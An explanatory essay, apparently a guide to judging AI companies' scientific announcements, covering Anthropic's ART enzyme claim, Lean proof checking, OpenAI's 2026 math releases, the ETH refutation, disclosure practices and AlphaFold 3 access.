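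An agent found ART during a detour, when it was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Anthropic's scientists later found that the phage makes a set of distinct short RNAs from the array. In published data on one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them for something.

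Anthropic described the discovery in a blog post, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), and in a technical report by six of its staff, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote about it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) sets many of these statements side by side, and they differ in useful ways.

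| Part of the claim | Blog post | Technical report | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work" | None during the search; afterwards "the authors directed the analysis" | Claude found it "mostly, though not entirely" |
| Novelty | Others knew the enzyme; Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the array and partner | "a novel family" of enzymes | A Stanford team had found a system "in some ways similar" |
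| Importance | It shares features with a handful of systems that cut, copy or paste DNA | The team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active | Its usefulness, "if any", isn't yet clear |

Some differences between the documents are harmless. The post mentions roughly 950 agents and 21 hours, which are just rounded figures.

The difference in human involvement matters more. Yoon and colleagues report that the agents first searched without human intervention, and that the authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The blog post leaves out that direction and says the scientists contributed only a prompt and laboratory work. Amodei's "mostly, though not entirely" is closer to the report than the post is, although he also used the phrase "Claude-led discovery". The post is also inconsistent with its own description of the research group, whose aim is a way of working in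 which "agents collaborate with humans in every step". Anthropic may have meant that as a goal rather than a description of this project, but a reader could easily take it either way.

The post's individual statements about ART's importance are careful, and Anthropic says plainly that it doesn't know what ART does. The post opens, though, with three oddities in nature that became famous tools: enzymes that cut DNA at chosen places, a heat-resistant enzyme used to copy DNA, and CRISPR. These stories are true, but all three are successes. To judge what will become of ART, readers would also need to know how many other odd patterns in bacterial and viral DNA led nowhere, and nobody has a good count of those.

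Journalists picked up different parts of this. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) has the most cautious headline. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, followed Amodei more closely, with a subheading that says the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own" and that any use remains unclear. The summary in SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026) says Anthropic's biologists used AI to identify enzymes that "work in a new way". That credits the people more than the headline does, but it claims more about the enzymes than Anthropic knows, because nobody has yet shown that they work at all.

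### Mario Rodríguez Mestre's earlier work

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the *New York Times* that he had seen the pattern first. He said his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022, when he came across them in unusually large phages. The team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year. It hadn't published any of this, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts and had shared unpublished findings with it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article.

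Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't prove that it did. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, and that he thought the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the *Times* that many people in the field knew about these systems.

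Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work" on ART. It also said that Claude had not been trained on any users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

This reply addresses only part of what Mestre said. Even if everything in Anthropic's statement is true, his team could have noticed the repeats first. The post would then be wrong to suggest that Claude was first, but Claude would still have found them independently, which matters most for judging the model's ability. Scientists generally give priority to whoever publishes first, partly because it is hard to check what anyone knew in private. By that rule Anthropic has a good claim, unless an older paper turns up.

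If Mestre's notes did reach the model, the claim about ability would be weaker too, because Claude might have been remembering the pattern. Yoon and colleagues have some evidence against this. The session records show the agent examining the DNA directly and remarking on the repeats, and the researchers traced this behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it plausible that the agent noticed the repeats in the DNA rather than remembering them. It doesn't fully settle why the agent thought they were worth pursuing, and outsiders can't inspect the training data or the model's internal signals. A fairly direct test would be to give the same brief to a model trained before Mestre's team began sharing its findings and see whether it also reports ART. A success would be strong evidence against a leak, though a failure might only mean that the older model was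 weaker.

Anthropic posted a version of its report on a public preprint server on 11 October. Five days later, Recul noted that no outsider could compare the two bodies of work because Mestre's was still unpublished. By then, neither side had produced evidence that settled the matter.

Other scientists' opinions of the biology were mostly favourable but restrained. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read the report before the announcement and found it "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation. Anthropic chose to quote him in its post, so his view may not be representative of experts. Even so, he didn't say that ART was important or new. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

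### Can a model be the discoverer?

The argument over ART is partly about facts, such as who directed the analysis, and partly about what "discover" means. Hunt (2026) reported on it for CNN in *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*.

The case for crediting Claude is that it did something biologists would call a discovery if a colleague had done it. Biologists normally search such large databases with programs that look for features chosen in advance, and these miss anything odd that the biologists didn't think of. A person reading the sequences can notice such things but can't read billions of them. Yoon and colleagues argue that Claude did the part that used to need a person. Nobody had told it to look for repeats, but it noticed them, decided they were unusual and checked whether anyone had described them.

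Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin is less generous. He told CNN that these systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and observed that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Those authors picked reverse transcriptases, a family that had already yielded several useful tools for biology. They decided which of the 19 reports deserved months of laboratory time, and did the experiments. Anthropic's team also works on training Claude in biology, so some of the team's expertise may have been in Claude before anyone wrote the prompt.

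The point about training doesn't prove much by itself, since human biologists also learn from teachers and other people's papers. The choice of question is a stronger objection, but science has never had a settled rule for dividing credit between the person who sets up a search and the one who notices something. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a doctoral student, spotted a strange signal in the data from a radio telescope she had helped build. It came from the first known pulsar. The Nobel Prize went to her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and to Martin Ryle, and people still argue about whether she should have shared it.

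An author has to answer for the work, and leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science* don't accept AI systems as authors because, they argue, a program can't take responsibility for a mistake. Anthropic followed that custom in its report, which has "Autonomous AI agents" in the title but lists six people in the byline. But OpenAI argued in August that putting a human name on a proof that came entirely from an AI would misrepresent both the system's part and human intellectual work. It attributed the mathematical arguments to the model, while its staff took responsibility for their correctness. That seems sensible, since readers need to know where an idea came from and whom to ask about errors.

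Anthropic and its human critics also both have an interest in who gets the credit. Anthropic sells Claude, and "Claude discovered" advertises its product better than "our biologists discovered, using Claude". The critics' own standing depends on people continuing to be the ones who make discoveries.

A drug company thinking of paying for Claude needs to know what the model would find without Anthropic's biologists to write the brief and sort the reports. One success isn't enough to show that. It would help to know how many of the other 18 reports held up, and how well the agents do when someone with less expertise writes the brief. It would also help to see the brief, because "high-level direction" could describe a two-line prompt or one that contains most of the strategy. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* links to the prompt used for its protein designs.

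### Reading the two documents side by side

Sumner's scales also work for AI announcements. A reader rates each document's wording from cautious to bold, one part of the claim at a time. The wording below is invented but close to what companies write.

| Part of the claim | Cautious | Bolder | Boldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | "We know of no published account of this" | "Nobody has published this" | "Nobody had noticed this before" |
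| Credit | "Our scientists found it with help from the model" | "The model found it, mostly by itself" | "The model discovered it autonomously" |
| Importance | "We don't know what it does" | "It resembles a useful tool" | "It could transform medicine" |

It is best to start with the technical report, before reading the announcement. The title and abstract aren't enough, since companies also write those to attract attention, and Anthropic's report on ART has "autonomous" in its title. The methods section is more useful because researchers have to describe their steps in order there. A reader can note who chose the problem, wrote the prompt, picked the candidate from the list, directed the analysis and ran the experiment. If the report doesn't say who did a step, it is safer to assume that a person did.

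The next step is to find the sentence in the announcement that corresponds to each of these notes. Much of the difference is in small changes of wording. Weil replaced "listed as open" with "previously unsolved". In the ART post, "limited to" ruled out the human direction that the report describes. Where the announcement makes a stronger claim without extra evidence, it is usually better to keep the report's wording, because its authors expect specialists to check it. Sometimes the announcement is more cautious. The ART post says plainly that scientists already knew about the enzyme, while the report's abstract calls the family "novel" without mentioning this.

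Checking a claim of novelty also requires sources other than the announcement and the report. The authors may not know about an older paper, or may have left it out, in which case the two documents will agree and both be wrong. Specialists in the same narrow subject are the most likely to notice, and in all three of these cases they spoke up within days. Most readers lose nothing by waiting a week or two before repeating a claim of novelty. Specialists have a stake in being recognized as first, so their objections need evidence too. Miller could cite a published paper that anyone can compare with OpenAI's proof, but Mestre so far can't cite one.

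Companies sometimes edit an announcement after criticism, so it also helps to keep a dated copy or look for one in a public web archive. The corrected version is the fairer guide to what the company now claims, but news stories from the first day will often still be based on the old one.

Read this way, the ART claim is smaller than the headline but still interesting. Claude agents, following a brief from Anthropic's biologists, picked out a row of repeats beside a known viral enzyme. As far as Anthropic knows, nobody had published a description of the combination, and what it does for the virus is still unknown.

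## What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. When a company publishes a proof in Lean, a reader can check whether it is correct without trusting the company or following the argument, but she still has to work out what statement it proves.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. The statement might be that for every number there is a larger prime. It relies on definitions of words such as "prime". Many of these come from Mathlib, a large library that mathematicians share, but an author can also write new ones. The proof derives the statement from the definitions and earlier theorems, one logical step at a time.

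A small program called the kernel goes through these steps and rejects the proof if any of them doesn't follow. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof. The kernel could contain a mistake, but it is short enough for specialists to read closely, and programmers have written separate kernels that can recheck the same proof.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, and most mathematicians readily accept them. One lets an author pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. An author can also add other axioms, or write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including assumptions made in the earlier results it uses, and a missing step appears as `sorryAx`. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof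 has no gaps. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) used this command to audit every successful proof from three AI systems.

A machine-checked proof does not establish that the statement it proves means what the company says it means. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements".

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

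The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose a company announces that its model has proved it, and publishes a Lean proof of this statement:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
  p > N ∧ q > N ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2
```

In words, for every number N there are two different primes, p and q, both larger than N and at most 2 apart. That sounds right. The kernel accepts the proof, and the list of axioms contains only the standard three.

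The mistake is in the minus sign. The symbol ℕ means that p and q are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which can't be negative. When ordinary subtraction would give a negative answer, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers gives 0, so 5 − 11 is 0, which is at most 2. To prove the statement, the model only has to take any two primes above N and call the smaller one p. Euclid showed more than 2,000 years ago that such primes always exist. The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but it doesn't establish anything about twin primes.

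A reader can catch this without understanding the proof. She can look up what each symbol means in Lean, including the minus sign. She can try an example that ought to fail, such as 5 and 11, and see that the statement accepts it. She can also replace the 2 with a 0. Two different primes can't be 0 apart, so the new statement should be false, yet the same proof still works. The repair is to avoid subtraction and ask for a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime:

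```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

The easy proof no longer works on this version.

Extra assumptions can cause a similar problem. A theorem may hold only if Smith's conjecture is true, while the announcement leaves out that condition. `#print axioms` doesn't reveal this, because the assumption is part of the theorem's statement. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, including a tool that lists which assumptions a proof actually uses. If the assumptions contradict one another, anything follows from them, so it is worth asking for an example that satisfies them all.

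In a real release the statements are much longer than these, though still tiny compared with the proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the ten Lean proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026. The statements made up 0.263% of the Lean text, but they used 218 definitions that OpenAI's files introduced, and a reader would have to compare each of those with its usual meaning. According to OpenAI's records, no human specialist had done so.

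Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem takes some effort. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem used in quantum computing theory. The team and one of the original paper's authors then read the main statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic vocabulary, looking for weakened conclusions and unwanted assumptions.

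Some checks can be automated. Those in *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026) include rerunning the finished proofs through the kernel in a fresh session and confirming that they prove the statements written in a separate file. This guards against a file that displays one statement and proves another. It can't show that the statements in the separate file match the book, so the project relied on an AI review for that.

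### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, from algebra to theoretical computer science. Most came from a model that it hadn't released. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues went through the release in its first four days and collected most of these figures:

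| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those given |
| Solved completely, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved only in special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Published with the prompt | 10 | 3% of the 372 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 0.4% of the 722 |
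| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 | |

A Lean certificate is a proof that anyone can check with Lean's kernel. About 156 of the results had a complete certificate, so those theorems are proved as written in the Lean files.

The figure of 372 includes partial solutions. If only complete solutions count, the model's success rate was about 6% instead of 9%, which is still remarkable for problems that mathematicians had not solved. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, but the two rates are hard to compare without knowing how hard each set of problems was.

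OpenAI also said that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. If the three-hour figure covers only the successful attempts, and the failures took just as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours for every result it published.

The other 58% of the results had no complete certificate. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of them might contain errors. A missing certificate doesn't mean that the model found a mistake while trying to write one. The research group Epoch AI describes an 18-page paper that was hard to put into Lean because it used a deep result that nobody had added to the library. The paper could cite that result, but the Lean version had to prove it from scratch.

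On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from it. A proof checker's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. The 14 repairs are less alarming, since Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in mathematics at this level.

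Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. The 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is meant to show that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the 372 results, lists this proof among those where human checking would matter most.

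People found many of the papers very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee quotes a senior colleague who, as a journal editor, would have put one "straight into the bin". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow was more patient, pointing out in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that people's first versions are often badly written too, and that he assumes any new proof is wrong until it convinces him. Bad writing is a serious problem for a result without a certificate, because only human readers can check it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI exercise in which an attempt looked likely to be correct until experts criticised it and OpenAI reassessed it.

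Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and the response described it as "a serious hallucination". An AI model's assessment of a proof, favorable or not, is much weaker evidence than a kernel check.

### What outside checking has found

On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. This is much harder for some statements than for others. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros lie in a certain strip, where mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin sliver. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, so there was little room for a mistake like the one with the twin primes. Outsiders also reran the check.

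Better confirmation came a month later. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic. The hypothesis is that all the zeros in question lie on a single line outside OpenAI's strip. OpenAI's result about the zeta function follows immediately, so a competitor has in effect confirmed it by proving something stronger.

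Aaronson also reports a result that is consistent with one from the October release. In October, OpenAI proved that a computer can multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers in roughly n to the power 9/4 steps. In November, it proved that no method can achieve a lower power. If the October method had been impossibly fast, the November proof would have contradicted it. But both results came from the same company, so they are less independent than the two on the zeta function.

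The most serious criticism is of an earlier OpenAI result, its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. It also proves that no program can translate mathematics into Lean faithfully in every case.

If they are right about Navier–Stokes, the Lean proof can't show that the written argument is correct, and a mathematician who wants to learn from that argument has to check it separately. The theorem could still stand if the Lean statement is right, because the Lean proof may reach it by a different route. Their general theorem doesn't stop a person from reading a particular statement and seeing that it is right. Researchers have begun to test how well such reviews work, with benchmarks such as *LeanReviewBench* (2026).

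### The undisclosed method

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed its method. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, and nobody outside OpenAI could use the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that other researchers also complained about this. In most sciences, a result isn't worth much if nobody can repeat it because its authors won't say how they got it.

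You don't have to trust the author of a machine-checked proof to accept the result. If a stranger says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers, and it doesn't matter whether the stranger used a clever method, guessed or copied the answer. A Lean proof works the same way, so OpenAI's theorems would be true no matter how the company found the proofs.

Marcus and his opponents are both right, because OpenAI made two different claims. The first is that the theorems are true, which readers can check themselves for the results with certificates. The second is that a model found the proofs, mostly from a single prompt and in about three hours each. A Lean file contains no evidence about who found the proof, how long it took or what help they had, so readers mostly have to trust OpenAI on the second claim.

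Checking the Lean proof can't settle the dispute over how the Navier–Stokes result was produced, just as no proof check could settle the one in August over missing citations. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the same problem. According to Information Age, they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. Alpöge has since worked with a competitor, though that doesn't make him wrong.

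Although OpenAI didn't disclose its method, it is hard to imagine how it could have got about 156 checked solutions to open problems at once without a very capable model, whatever the prompts said. The missing information leaves much more doubt about details such as how much the staff helped and how the model would do on problems that somebody else chose. Those details would matter to a company deciding whether to pay for the model, but a mathematician who wants to use one of the theorems wouldn't need them.

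### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The best-confirmed result of the autumn concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Given n on-off switches and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed number c above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so the work grows exponentially with n whatever method is used.

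The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation on Monday 26 October, as AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports. Anthropic says its model had found the method ten days earlier without any human input. Both papers give a method that takes about 2^(nf) steps, where f is a constant times log log n ÷ √(log n). As n grows, f shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below any fixed positive number, which refutes ETH.

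The Lean proof that OpenAI published was for a slightly different statement. It has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n, which makes the method slower. This is a real case of a checked theorem that differs from the advertised one, so a reader needs to know whether the difference matters. The table leaves out the constant and uses logarithms to base 2:

| Number of switches | f in OpenAI's paper | f in OpenAI's Lean proof |
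|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1 | 4 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2^16,777,216 | 0.006 | 0.14 |

The checked version shrinks far more slowly but still goes to zero, so it also refutes ETH. Stefan Szeider confirmed this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* the day after the announcement. He read OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result with the slower rate. Fortnow also mentioned the difference in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

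Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Lean's kernel checked the proof itself. The headline is accurate only about the comparison between the Lean statement and the paper, which Anthropic left to AI models. Anthropic says in its files that no machine checks whether the two match, and that it kept the statement short so that people could check. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' statements but didn't compare them with the papers.

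Both Lean proofs also count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers count them on something closer to an ordinary computer. Computer scientists have long known that an ordinary computer can imitate such machines without losing much time, so this gap couldn't have kept ETH from being disproved. Carlos Toledo, who builds his checking tools with Claude, reported in November that he had closed most of the gap in Lean, though parts of his argument are still in prose.

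People outside the companies then produced their own proofs. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that gave up some speed for a simpler argument. Fortnow hadn't verified the companies' proofs himself, but he thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast", and he told readers to start with O'Donnell's version. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof in November that was only 18 pages long. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own.

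This is about the strongest confirmation a company's result can get. The kernel rules out a wrong step, and Szeider's reading makes it very unlikely that the proof establishes the wrong statement. Agreement between the two companies adds less than it seems to, because both models reached the same speed and may have used similar ideas from the same literature. The outsiders' proofs weren't fully independent, since they came after the companies' papers. But somebody who writes a shorter proof has to understand why the result is true, and none of these people had a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic being right.

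Official human review has been slower. OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed ETH. Novaknown reports that they took no payment and told colleagues that their involvement wasn't a certification. Their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* invited other theorists to take part. By late November they had issued no report, and Impagliazzo had told *Science* that he wasn't 100% certain. Novaknown concludes that no person has confirmed either company's proof, and draws a comparison with a famous algorithm by László Babai, in which a colleague found a serious error after 14 months. But Babai's proof had no Lean version. The slow review of these two long papers is a reason to be careful about their explanations, but it gives little reason to doubt the theorem.

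Other researchers are already building on it. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 can replace ETH for many purposes. This hypothesis rules out only methods far faster than the new one, and it may well be true. Fortnow adds that results that relied on ETH may still be correct, but they now need another argument.

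The refutation has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method tries every possible setting whenever the puzzle has fewer than 2^131,071 switches and conditions, so it saves nothing on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines ways to make Anthropic's method useful on smaller puzzles, and finds that methods of that kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 switches, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

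## What a company must disclose for others to check its work

A reader can recheck a Lean proof using only the published file. Outsiders can check most other results only as far as the company's disclosures allow. Nine kinds of disclosure matter most, and some are much easier to verify than others.

### From the least to the most checkable

| Disclosure | What outsiders can learn from it | How they could tell if it was false or incomplete |
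|---|---|---|
| Human help | What the model can do alone | Hardly at all, unless somebody recorded the whole project |
| Denominator (the number of attempts) | How often the method works | Only from the company's own logs |
| Compute (the amount of computing) | What a repeat would cost | Roughly, by running a similar job |
| Financial ties | Who gains if people believe the result | Partly, from public records |
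| Search for prior work | Whether the result is likely to be new | By searching again |
| Prompts and transcripts | What the staff told the model, and what it did | By rerunning the prompts, if they can use the model |
| Data | Whether the analysis gives the reported figures | By redoing the analysis, though this may not reveal missing records |
| Code | Whether the method does what the paper describes | By reading it and running it |
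| Model access | Whether the model works on cases the company didn't choose | By trying it |

A company must first disclose how people helped its model, because that help often leaves no trace. In early 2026 OpenAI entered First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. The rules didn't allow people to help the models. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, had asked the model to clarify some proofs after experts commented, and had sometimes picked the best of a few attempts. That was candid, but it's hard to tell from "sometimes" how often staff helped, and The Stack reports that the researchers hadn't kept clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI thought the model might have solved five of the ten problems, but nobody can now say how many it would have solved alone.

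A company can disclose more of one item and less of another from one release to the next. In August, OpenAI published complete Lean certificates for all ten of its results under an open licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Willison (2026) noticed at once that it gave no count of attempts. In October, OpenAI gave the count but had complete certificates for fewer than half of the results.

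A company could make its count easier to believe by publishing a digital fingerprint of its list of problems before starting work on them. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone edits the list. When the company later published the list, readers could confirm that nobody had removed the failures. The company might still have tried the problems privately beforehand and listed only the promising ones, so a suspicious reader would also want an outsider to see the computing logs.

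An average can hide how much computing a particular result took. OpenAI gave an average of three hours per result in October, but Leech and colleagues report that the result on the Riemann zeta function didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more computing.

Readers depend mostly on what people declare about their financial ties, because a search of public records can miss most company funding, as happened in the study of social media research.

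A search for prior work is easier to check because others can repeat it, especially if the company names the databases, search terms and date. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement by mathematicians, warns that AI models frequently fail to cite the human work they draw on. It also asks individual researchers to disclose their use of AI, according to the London Mathematical Society.

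A full transcript would show which ideas came from the staff. OpenAI's ten summaries from October are not enough, because anyone who shortens a transcript may cut an important hint from the staff. OpenAI called the summaries "reasoning traces", a label that Leech and colleagues reject. Even a full transcript could have been edited, and readers can't check that without access to the model.

When a company releases its data and code, outsiders can check more of the work themselves, which is how they caught Sakana's mistake so quickly. Outsiders must be able to read the code as well as run it, as critics of Google's chip method found.

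Model access is the most useful of the nine disclosures because it lets outsiders choose their own tests. Access through a company's website is more limited, since the company can change the model without telling anyone or restrict what people may ask it. Scientists who download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can keep testing the same version.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape of a protein together with the molecules attached to it, such as DNA or a possible drug. Google DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, its sister drug-discovery company, and *Nature* published their paper on 8 May 2024. *Nature* normally expects authors to share the code behind their main claims, and DeepMind had done so for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. For AlphaFold 3, the editors instead accepted pseudocode, a step-by-step description that a computer can't run.

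Scientists could use a website instead. At first it allowed ten predictions a day, for non-commercial work only, and accepted only a short list of small molecules. A biologist could compare its protein predictions with newly measured structures, but she couldn't submit a drug molecule of her choice, so she couldn't properly test the claim that mattered most to drug companies.

A group of scientists protested in an open letter to *Nature*, and more than 1,000 people signed it. Roland Dunbrack, who helped write the letter, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. *Nature* defended its decision in an editorial later that month, noting that its policy allows exceptions. It argued that journals should work with companies because companies pay for most of the world's research and often don't publish the results.

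DeepMind soon promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could request the weights, and DeepMind decided each request. The terms also prohibited using the model's predictions to train a similar one.

By then other teams had built their own versions from the published description. The startup Chai Discovery released one in September, and MIT researchers released another, Boltz-1, in November and allowed commercial use. So the paper explained the method well enough for experts to rebuild it. But a rebuilt model can't confirm the original's scores. If it does worse, the published scores may be inflated, or the team that rebuilt it may have made a mistake.

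Access to the original model has let outside researchers run tests that a company might not think of or might not want to publish. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered a protein so that a molecule it normally holds should no longer fit, and AlphaFold 3 still put the molecule in the same place. That suggests the model had partly learned where such molecules usually sit instead of the physics that keeps them there, which a high score on ordinary proteins wouldn't have revealed.

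### The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it began training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI hadn't yet decided how to release the results. The same day, nine scholars launched the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) to advise OpenAI and any other AI company that affects mathematics. The members include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group.

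OpenAI first approached some of AGMAI's members about an external advisory board, but they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) traces OpenAI's approach to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a protest statement endorsed by nearly 8,000 mathematicians.

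The members take no pay for this work, and Hairer writes that they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. The group has a small indirect tie to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) lists the Institute for Advanced Study and the École normale supérieure, where one member works, among the first institutions to get a year of free access, worth about $200 a month per person. OpenAI planned to offer the same to 100,000 researchers, so this seems unlikely to influence the group, but AGMAI doesn't mention it on its home page.

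Hairer expected AI companies to quote the group however it suited them, or to ignore it. He joined anyway, partly because mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain afterwards. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards.

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), eight days after the launch. A "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, but that may be less than half, and people who answer such a survey probably have stronger opinions than those who don't.

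The document first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. The rest is advice for companies that do it anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, she should publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands it yet, the company should publish the information others need to check it and help pay for the work of understanding it.

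### What OpenAI followed

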